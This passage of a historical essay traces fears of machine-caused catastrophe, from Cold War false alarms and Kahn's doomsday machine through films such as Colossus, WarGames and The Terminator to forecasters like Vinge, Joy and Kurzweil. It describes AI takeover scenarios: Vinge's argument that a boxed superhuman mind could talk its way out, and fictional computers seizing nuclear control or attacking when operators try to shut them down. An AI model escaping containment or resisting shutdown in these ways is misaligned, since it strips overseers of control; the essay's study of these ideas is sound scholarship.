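Odom's doubts soon looked reasonable. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a set of White House papers, contains Brown's report to Carter on an error at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado that watched for attacks.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. On 9 November the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically passed it on to other command centres, as it would a real warning. NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid.

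Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. Both places received data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches to match the display. The display also showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars had found none.

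An officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, its members decided that there was no attack. Ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Kimball (2019) also writes that the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown was better placed to know, though he had a reason to be reassuring. His figure of six minutes is hard to reconcile with the National Security Archive's statement that NORAD concluded after eight minutes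 that an attack was under way.

The most famous detail is a pair of phone calls that Odom made in the middle of the night to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Odom first said that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when Odom called again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The Archive also calls it a distortion to say, as most accounts do, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Nobody explained how the test software had reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be repeated.

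### A 46-cent chip and reflected sunlight

NORAD's computers regularly sent other command centres messages giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally "000". On 3 June 1980, one computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages showed 2 missiles and then 200. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Commanders went no further because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The fault returned three days later, while NORAD was running the computers to find its cause, and crews started their engines again. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip and a badly designed message. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests.

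On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but he admitted that he had not been certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the alarm.

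In all these cases a person stopped the alarm from going further, which reassured Brown. He warned Carter to expect more false alerts but was confident that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, was disturbed by officials' complacency about false alerts, which he said were not rare. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, later argued that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and go on alert themselves, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

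A few errors caught in time cannot show whether Brown or Sagan was right, because a reliable system and a lucky one could both have produced the same record. The errors do show that the fear of accidental nuclear war had a basis in real equipment failures. They are not evidence that a machine would turn against its makers, because the equipment was malfunctioning and had no aims of its own.

### Kahn's doomsday machine and the Soviet Perimeter system

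Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, had already imagined a weapon that would go off without anyone being able to intervene. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine excerpt from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its owners bury it deep underground, where no enemy can reach it, and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets off the device.

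Kahn first judged the machine only as a deterrent to direct attack. "Barring such things as coding errors", it seemed ideal, because no Soviet leader could gain anything by attacking. He then imagined extending it to lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to build their own machine and write their own list, and the first paragraph of each list would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

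Kahn rejected the machine because deterrence might fail anyway, and the machine would then kill too many people "too automatically". He argued that control by political leaders would not make it acceptable, since no country would spend billions to give a few individuals power over everyone's life.

Kahn described the doomsday machine to criticise how other people thought about nuclear war. According to the magazine's introduction, the orthodox view in 1960 was that such a war would be total, automatic and impossible to stop. Kahn wanted options between surrender and the end of the world, and the machine took the orthodox view to an extreme that nobody would accept. He then described a "Homicide Pact Machine", in which an attack automatically leads each side to destroy the other. He thought it had many of the same faults in a milder form, and was dangerous because some people no longer found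 it bizarre. Many later readers missed the criticism and treated the doomsday machine as his proposal. Kahn's former colleague Daniel Ellsberg, in an extract published by WTTW, says that Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine from Kahn for the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

The closest thing to a doomsday machine that anyone is known to have built is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter would be used only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the country's leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

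Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter used ordinary nuclear missiles and left the last step to the officers in the bunker. It may have made a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who are sure their country can retaliate after an attack have less need to launch on a warning. But the American analyst Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, was uneasy that so few people would control the launch with so much automation around them. How the system worked, and for how long, remains uncertain because most of the evidence is still in Russian archives.

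### Edwards's closed world

The historian Paul Edwards argues that computers shaped how Americans imagined the Cold War as well as how they prepared to fight it. In *We Defend Every Place*, the first chapter of his book *The Closed World* (1996), he uses "closed-world discourse" to mean the language, technologies and practices that supported a vision of automated, centrally controlled power over the whole globe. He took the term from Shakespeare criticism, where a closed world is a setting, such as a besieged castle, in which everything people do leads back to one central conflict. In the Cold War, that setting was the whole planet. Computers made central control of large forces practical and encouraged officials to think of world politics as a system they could manage.

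Edwards's first piece of evidence is Operation Igloo White, an American bombing campaign in Laos from 1967 to 1972. The Air Force scattered sensors disguised as twigs and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a supply route for communist forces in Vietnam. When a sensor picked up noise or body heat, a white "worm" moved across a screen in Thailand. Computers worked out its speed and direction, and jets bombed the spot, usually within five minutes and sometimes without the pilot releasing the bombs himself.

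The campaign cost about $1 billion a year, and officials claimed that it had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that the Air Force had claimed far more trucks for the previous year than were thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with recordings of truck engines and bags of urine. In 1972 they launched a major offensive with tanks, yet officials still counted Igloo White as a success.

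This is good evidence that faith in automated control could survive clear signs of failure, but weaker evidence that metaphors produced that faith, because Air Force officers also had budgets and careers to protect. The role of metaphor is similarly uncertain in the case of SAGE. Jindal, in *Book Notes*, quotes Edwards calling it "a dream, a myth, a metaphor for total defense", and in the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards*, Edwards stresses that it began with academic scientists and engineers, not with the needs of the military. But Valley had found real faults in a radar station, so SAGE could have been a practical response to them as well as a myth.

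Edwards is more persuasive about simulation. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so planners had to study one through models and games. He argues that these came to matter more politically than the weapons. The NORAD alarm supports this argument better than Igloo White does, because for a few minutes trained officers had to treat a simulated war as possibly real. Edwards also says the atomic bomb became the "cultural representative of apocalypse". If so, people who later described AI as a danger to the whole world could draw on an image of the world's end that was already linked to computers and owed little directly to scripture.

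### The campaign against automated missile defence

In 1981 researchers at a Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started a mailing list for colleagues worried about nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. One of the group's founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE. The group opposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, through which the military funded AI research, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for automatic defences against Soviet missiles. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes the group's early history.

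Its members argued that these systems would probably contain software errors and that nobody should build them. They described the missile defence as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had a few minutes to compare the display with the sensors, and an instant response would have left them no time to do so.

The best-known critic was David Parnas, a computer scientist who sat on a government panel about the computers that missile defence would need. In July 1985 the *New York Times* reported his resignation from the panel, which paid $1,000 a day, in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). He said that no one could ever program the system reliably or assume that it would work against a salvo of nuclear missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985),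 the essays he submitted with his resignation, he insisted that his conclusions did not rest on political judgements. Programmers normally find errors by using a program in realistic conditions, which for this program would have meant a nuclear war. Wiener's war game presents a similar difficulty.

Other computer scientists disagreed. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of John McCarthy, one of Minsky's co-authors on the Dartmouth proposal, admits to system failures in the space programme but accuses the critics of wishful thinking, suggesting that they believed the software was impossible because they did not want the defence. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls a 1985 MIT debate on the question between four prominent computer scientists. The United States never built the system, so nobody found out whether Parnas was right.

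Members of the Palo Alto group also discussed whether to call such weapons wrong or only say that they would not work. A technical argument let them speak as experts, but it would lose its force if someone wrote reliable software. Edwards, then a graduate student, combined the moral and technical arguments in a 1985 magazine article. Kreitner (2025) reports in *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI* that Edwards wrote that computers would always be "untrustworthy nuclear guardians" because their programmers cannot foresee every situation. He proposed putting the weapons aside.

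These critics feared that computers would be too unreliable for the job, whereas Turing and Good had written about machines that would be too capable. Both concerns are reasons not to hand control to a machine, but they need different evidence. A record of software failures supports Parnas, but it could also suggest that a machine takeover is less likely, since a takeover would require software that works extremely well.

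### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists who had helped develop the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and it introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947. According to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), midnight represents apocalypse, and the approach to midnight represents the countdown to a nuclear explosion. A board of experts sets the hands each year by judgement, so 85 seconds does not correspond to any particular probability of disaster.

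On 27 January 2026 the board set the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its statement lists AI among the dangers, with nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biology. The board worries that people could use AI to design new pathogens and spread false information. It also worries that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces, and it asks them to discuss guidelines for this, particularly in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

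The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies*, which accompanies the statement, reports that the head of US Strategic Command expects that a human will always make the final decision on nuclear weapons, though AI might help to prepare it. The board replies that relying too heavily on opaque systems could be dangerous even with a human making that decision. Neither text mentions machines that take control of humanity. The board treats AI mainly as something that makes other catastrophes more likely, a view closer to the concerns of Parnas and Edwards than to those of Good.

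### How far AI resembles the bomb

Later warnings often compare AI itself with nuclear weapons. A widely signed statement of 2023, for example, mentioned both in one sentence about the risk of extinction. Like the nuclear danger, the danger in these warnings is fast and irreversible, and it involves a single decisive event and an arms race. The warnings didn't necessarily get all of these features from the bomb. Revelation also has a decisive event, and the idea of speed could come from ordinary experience with computers. The link to nuclear weapons is strongest for Wiener's war game and Good's plan to avoid rival American and Russian machines.

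Software can act before people have time to check it, much as a missile can arrive before they have time to think. The comparison is limited because developers can make an AI system wait for approval, whereas nobody can lengthen a missile's flight. Developers may come under pressure to remove the delay, however, if their competitors do not wait.

Whether an AI system can be recalled, as a launched missile cannot, depends on who holds it. A company can withdraw a system that runs only on its own computers, as long as it still controls them. If it publishes the system's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, it cannot recall the copies.

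A nuclear war would have a recognisable beginning, and physicists know from tests and from two destroyed cities what each bomb would do. Good's intelligence explosion would be just as sudden, but it is a prediction about a process that nobody has measured in the same way. A warning modelled on nuclear war also makes it easy to overlook that people could lose control slowly, by handing machines one task after another, as they do in Butler's letter.

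The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is most misleading when applied to the arms race. Rivals in both fields fear falling behind, but governments keep nuclear weapons in the hope of never using them, while companies and governments want AI because it is useful every day, so they would lose far more by giving it up. Nuclear rivals also restrain each other by threatening retaliation. An AI system that escaped its owner's control would endanger the owner as well as the rival, which makes it more like Kahn's doomsday machine than like a missile. Kahn was confident that revulsion would keep anyone from building his machine, because its purpose was to kill everyone, including its builders. AI developers expect their systems to be beneficial and disagree about the danger, so revulsion would not stop them from building a dangerous one.

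Arms control also works differently for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but anyone can copy software without leaving a visible trace. The comparison still partly holds, because companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train the most powerful systems, and these are easier to count.

The greatest difference is that a warhead has no goals. NORAD's faulty computer did nothing to stop the officers from discovering its error, whereas predictions of an AI takeover usually assume a system that would. The Cold War record contains no example of such a system, so it cannot show how likely one is. It is more informative about human supervision. The officers of 1979 recognised the false attack because they could check the display against independent satellites and radars. A commander whose only information came from the AI system recommending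 a launch would have no such check, even if the commander made the final decision.

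## Films and novels about machines that destroy humanity

Before electronic computers existed, writers had already imagined machines with their own aims and reasons to kill people. Their stories about the end of humanity differ most in who or what causes it. During the Cold War, writers tended to shift the blame from the people who build and operate machines to the machines themselves.

### Robots who want to be masters

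The Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote the play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in 1920, and it opened in Prague in January 1921. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Čapek's robots are living creatures made of artificial flesh, and a factory on an island sells them as workers. In the second act, the mail boat brings leaflets from a robot organisation ordering all robots to kill mankind, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

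In the third act the robots surround the factory's managers, who argue about whose fault it is. Alquist, the builder, blames all of them for pursuing profit and progress. Dr Gall confesses that he secretly altered the robots' "irritability". Helena, the general manager's wife, says she asked him to, because she thought robots that were more like humans would not hate people. But Busman, who keeps the accounts, works out that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million. He blames the number of robots, and says demand, not the management, determined how many were made.

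Čapek's play *R.U.R.* leaves open whether robots or people are to blame for humanity's destruction. The robots have a will of their own, and their leader, Radius, wants to be "master over others". But when Alquist, the last surviving human, asks why they killed everyone else, Radius answers that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate, and tells him to read history. Humanity was also dying out before the revolt, because people had stopped having children once robots did all the work. Čapek told critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

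The play ends with two robots who have fallen in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. This is close to the older sense of apocalypse, in which a new world replaces the old one, but few later stories kept that renewal.

### The war that nobody can stop

Mordecai Roshwald's novel *Level 7* (1959) is the diary of X-127, an officer deep underground whose job is to push the buttons that fire his country's missiles. The army chose men like him for their ability to behave like machines. When the order comes he pushes the buttons, and the war lasts 2 hours and 58 minutes. He learns afterwards that the order came from automatic systems rather than a person. Under a policy of launch on warning, the systems had responded to an accident and then to each other.

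In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a faulty component sends American bombers the code to attack Moscow. The crews have been told to ignore spoken orders to turn back, because an enemy could imitate the president's voice. They therefore ignore the real president too. He has New York destroyed to convince the Soviet leaders that the attack was an accident.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged general sends his bombers to attack under a plan meant for retaliation. One bomber with a damaged radio gets through, and its bomb sets off a Soviet doomsday machine like the one Kahn described. The Soviet leaders had not yet announced the machine, so it could not deter anyone.

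In these stories, a part breaks or a man goes mad, and then the equipment and the crews do what their designers and commanders intended. The machines have no desires of their own. Each rule makes sense on its own. For example, a crew that obeyed any voice on the radio would be easy to deceive. The disaster happens because nobody considered how the rules would work together after a mistake.

### From Colossus to Skynet

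In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the computer has a will of its own but does not want to exterminate anyone. An American president irreversibly hands control of the country's nuclear weapons to Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, because he expects a machine without emotions to keep the peace better than people can. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be linked to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. Colossus then takes control of the world and tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that people will come to love it.

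Good had imagined a similar union of American and Russian machines in 1962, though Jones may not have read him. In Jones's novel the union leads to tyranny, and Colossus and a president share the blame. Colossus chooses to threaten cities, but it can do so only because the president gave up the power to overrule it.

In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the great powers build computers to run a war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers, AM, becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. It acts out of hatred for human beings, because they gave it a mind and left it trapped.

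In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains the end of the world in a few sentences. He says that a defence computer, Skynet, became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them. Skynet started a nuclear war to do so, deliberately rather than through human error or equipment failure. The audience learns almost nothing about who built Skynet or why they trusted it.

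The remedy a story suggests depends on what causes the disaster. Readers of *Fail-Safe* might want better procedures for recalling bombers, but such procedures would do little against a machine that has decided to kill everyone. In the 1991 sequel to *The Terminator*, the heroes find the engineer whose research will lead to Skynet and blow up his laboratory.

This change had many exceptions. Čapek's robots already had a will in 1921, and *Terminator 2* makes humans partly responsible again, since Skynet attacks only after its operators try to switch it off. The change might also look weaker with a different choice of famous titles.

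### Cave and Dihal's four pairs

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. In each pair, the idea of control connects the hope to the fear.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people to live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more like machines |
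| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

Stories of extermination belong under uprising, the fear paired with the hope of dominance. This pairing helps explain why Colossus, AM and Skynet all begin as military computers, since their owners want a powerful weapon and then lose control of it. *R.U.R.* belongs to two pairs, because the robots make people unnecessary before they kill them.

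*Level 7* and *Fail-Safe* are harder to fit into the four pairs of hopes and fears. Their machines give people power over an enemy and then destroy their owners without ever turning against anyone. Someone who looked only for uprisings would miss these stories, although they are the closest to false alarms that have actually happened. The pairs show which hopes and fears writers have expressed, but not how many people share them.

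Cave and Dihal also argue that such ideas can influence how people develop, use and regulate AI. A survey of works makes this plausible, but showing that it happened requires evidence about particular decisions.

### WarGames and the president's question

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a NORAD computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing after he hangs up, and officers see what appears to be a Soviet attack on their screens, much as real officers did in 1979. The computer then tries to launch real missiles. It isn't malicious, and it stops when it learns, by playing against itself, that nobody can win.

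Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, had wondered whether anyone could really reach a computer like the one in the film by telephone. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) recounts that they asked Willis Ware, a RAND computer scientist who had helped design software for NORAD. Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. He had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967.

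*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". According to Kaplan, Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies that led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed 15 months later.

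The published text of that directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), concerns foreign powers, terrorists and criminals who might intercept messages or break into computers. It set up a steering group and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting government systems. It contains nothing about artificial intelligence or the control of nuclear weapons. Reagan's question could have covered a computer that starts a war by itself, but the officials who answered it treated it as a question about hacking.

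Records from the time also suggest a less dramatic account of the directive's origins. In a routing sheet attached to an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a CIA official described a small group that first met on 29 August to rewrite a 1977 telecommunications directive. The official noted that adding computers significantly changed the directive's scope, but did not mention the film. This is compatible with Kaplan's account, based on interviews as well as documents, since the group met less than three months after Reagan asked his question. The film probably brought an existing concern to the president's attention, and specialists already had an answer.

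Congress overrode the directive because it gave the NSA authority over civilian computers, even though the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. But New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that members of Congress watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on hacking, and that the resulting law developed into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

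### The Day After and public opinion

Researchers have studied how *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, affected ordinary viewers. They could use it to test whether a frightening story about the end of the world changes people's minds, although the film has no intelligent machine. About 100 million people watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would win people over, and conservatives feared it would.

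For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or armaments, or start a new movement against them. The one surprising change was in Reagan's favour, which the researchers described as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

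Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects because they asked about other things. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war more on their minds, rated their chances of surviving one lower, had less desire to survive it and felt less able to help prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

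Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to its publicity. That is plausible, but other news during that tense autumn could have had the same effect. Intentions to act are also weaker evidence than actions.

The two studies are compatible, since a film can make people gloomier about nuclear war without changing which policy they support. Support for a nuclear freeze also had little room to grow. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, notes that as many as eight in ten Americans already supported one in 1982. He also describes two families whom a news programme interviewed about the film. Both thought it argued against nuclear deterrence, and each kept its earlier opinion. One family called the film propaganda, and the other called it a slap in the face to the complacent.

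Reagan wrote in his memoirs that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed", but he still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe. Overpeck finds no immediate effect of the film on Reagan's foreign policy. *WarGames* may have had more effect on policy because it led to a narrow question that officials could answer, whereas *The Day After* dealt with a policy on which both sides had already made up their minds.

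### What experts dislike about the stories

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars in fields including computing, literature and AI ethics. The scholars complained that in the dominant stories AI either solves every problem or destroys humanity. The science fiction example they gave most often was *The Terminator*, followed by HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the topic drew attention away from the opportunities of AI and from critical and diverse voices. They wanted more stories about everyday uses of AI.

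Several also objected that the designers and operators in these stories are often invisible, so the machine takes the blame. The objection holds for *The Terminator* but not for *R.U.R.*, where the managers spend much of an act blaming one another, or for *Colossus*, whose main character is the designer. One scholar read *2001* as a story about a specification error, as Wiener might have, in which HAL puts the mission above the lives of the crew.

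The interviews are good evidence of what these scholars disliked, but not of what the public believes. Chubb and colleagues say they did not study the stories themselves, and they asked about dominant stories from the start. The scholars' complaint also depended partly on the technology of 2020. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one dismissed even human-level AI as a question for science fiction. AI has advanced so far since then that this is now a much weaker reason to reject the stories.

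### Whether the fear came from films

People who think the fear of AI comes from fiction can point to scientists who borrowed from it. Turing referred to *Erewhon*, and Wiener to "The Monkey's Paw". In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler says that dystopian stories directly influence AI researchers and their work. Her colleague Kanta Dihal adds that a US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device.

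Filmmakers also borrowed from researchers. Kubrick consulted both Good and Minsky about *2001*. Arthur C. Clarke wrote the novel alongside the film, and in it he credits "Minsky and Good" with a discovery that made computers like HAL possible. Ware advised the writers of *WarGames*, and *Dr. Strangelove* used Kahn's idea of a doomsday machine. But a film made with a scientist's advice did not necessarily take its central fear from science. *2001* contains little of Good's intelligence explosion, because HAL does not design better machines and threatens only the crew of one ship.

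Computers alarmed the public decades before *The Terminator*. Oxford University Press (2018) describes how newspapers reacted to the first computers in the 1940s. One article suggested that humans might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products", and reporters found an early version of Turing's ACE computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. The fear therefore did not originate with the later films, but it could have come from earlier fiction such as *R.U.R.*, which appeared a generation before these reports. Scientists and storytellers have borrowed from each other since Butler, and it may be impossible to say whether the fear began with science or with fiction.

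There is little evidence that films shaped what people now believe about AI. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people in Britain how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 14 mentioned fiction, and only two of those named *The Terminator*. Six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy, perhaps because its title was the phrase they had to explain. As the researchers say, these numbers are too small to support any conclusion, and people may not remember or mention the films that influenced them.

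A history of films and novels cannot show whether they changed what audiences expect from AI. Famous works survive because people enjoyed or admired them, and an audience can enjoy a story about killer robots without expecting such robots to exist. Overpeck criticises a film historian who admitted that it was unclear whether early nuclear films worked as propaganda but still insisted that "they must have had an effect on the audience". Many people mention *The Terminator* when they talk about AI, but this does not prove that the film shaped their views either, because some of them may have formed their opinion elsewhere and use the film only as a quick way to express it.

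## From the Singularity to human extinction in the writings of AI forecasters

Fiction did influence at least one important forecaster, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, but it gave him hope rather than fear. He got the idea of creating an intelligent machine from A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, which he came across at about the age of ten. In the novel, a giant computer oversees the contests that decide people's social rank. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he called the computer the most real thing in the book and remembered being disappointed as a child to realise that he was not a robot.

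Forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s expected machines to surpass people, and most looked forward to it. Between 2000 and 2002, three writers, Bill Joy, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, put catastrophe at the centre of their work. Later forecasters still describe a better future, but mostly as something humanity would lose in a catastrophe.

### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast that ten-thousand-dollar personal computers would perform like humans in forty years, as he recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998). A passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's* describes a future in which cultural change has swept away the human race, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec introduces this future by promising that what awaits is "not oblivion", although the description sounds like a warning on its own.

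Moravec reasoned that people already pass on much more than their genes, because knowledge also survives in books and computers. Once machines could repair, copy and improve themselves, he argued, human culture could go on evolving without human bodies. He also saw a gain for individuals. Much of what people learn is lost when they die, and he thought they would be able to preserve it by copying their minds into machines.

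In the interview with Blair, Moravec proposed a pension for all humans, funded by taxes on companies run by robots, with the retirement age gradually lowered to birth. Much later in his scenario, machines spreading through space would turn everything they met into computing material and store the old world as a simulation, whose inhabitants might carry on "as if nothing had happened". Whether anyone survives this depends on whether a copy of a person is that person, so readers who think it is not could see Moravec's happy ending as human extinction.

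Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was much less sure of a happy ending. In *The coming technological singularity*, which he presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own argument, since an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

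Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, because any country that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. Vinge thought that building strict rules into the machine would make it less able, so competitors would build one without them.

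Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results but did not consider it the most frightening. People might instead survive as animals do among humans, or minds like ours might become components of larger ones. At best there would be a golden age and something close to immortality. But a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and might come to feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He concluded that from one angle the best case looked much like the worst, and that the new era would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil.

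The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the hope for a Singularity most fully. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as forecasting that by about 2045 people will upload their brains to computers and achieve "the dreams of the ancient religions", including eternal life. Scholars of religion have emphasised the resemblance between this forecast and religious hopes.

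### Joy's alarm and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 and received part of his forthcoming book, which predicted that people would gain near immortality by merging with robots. Joy was sure the book understated the danger. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for *Wired*, Joy (2000) writes that one passage troubled him most. It argued that people would drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, without handing them power or losing it in a revolt. Readers learned only on the next page that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

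He also quoted Moravec's later book *Robot*, which compares people to South American marsupials. Placental mammals from the north wiped out nearly all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would drive the price of matter and energy beyond human reach, although taxes might support people for a long while.

Joy's own argument covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or an engineered organism might copy itself. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but these technologies might require only knowledge, in which case small groups could cause mass destruction. Companies were also developing them for profit and had no financial reason to publicise the dangers. Joy wanted researchers to give up some lines of work.

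Joy's article is also evidence about the influence of films and television. He had loved *Star Trek* as a teenager, and he wondered why its Borg, a destructive race of beings that are part robot, had not made him worry earlier. He had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction. He changed his mind because he heard a strong argument from someone he respected.

Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril*, agreeing that the dangers were real and saying he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he objected to abandoning whole fields, arguing that this would drive them underground and give the least responsible people a monopoly on the knowledge. He preferred narrow bans, for example on devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which had done little damage compared with the benefits of networks because people had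 developed defences in response. This is weak comfort about extinction, because people can develop defences in response to an attack only if they survive it. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, which is plausible if they see it coming.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed sides more completely than anyone else in this literature. In a post titled *Sites*, the teenage Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

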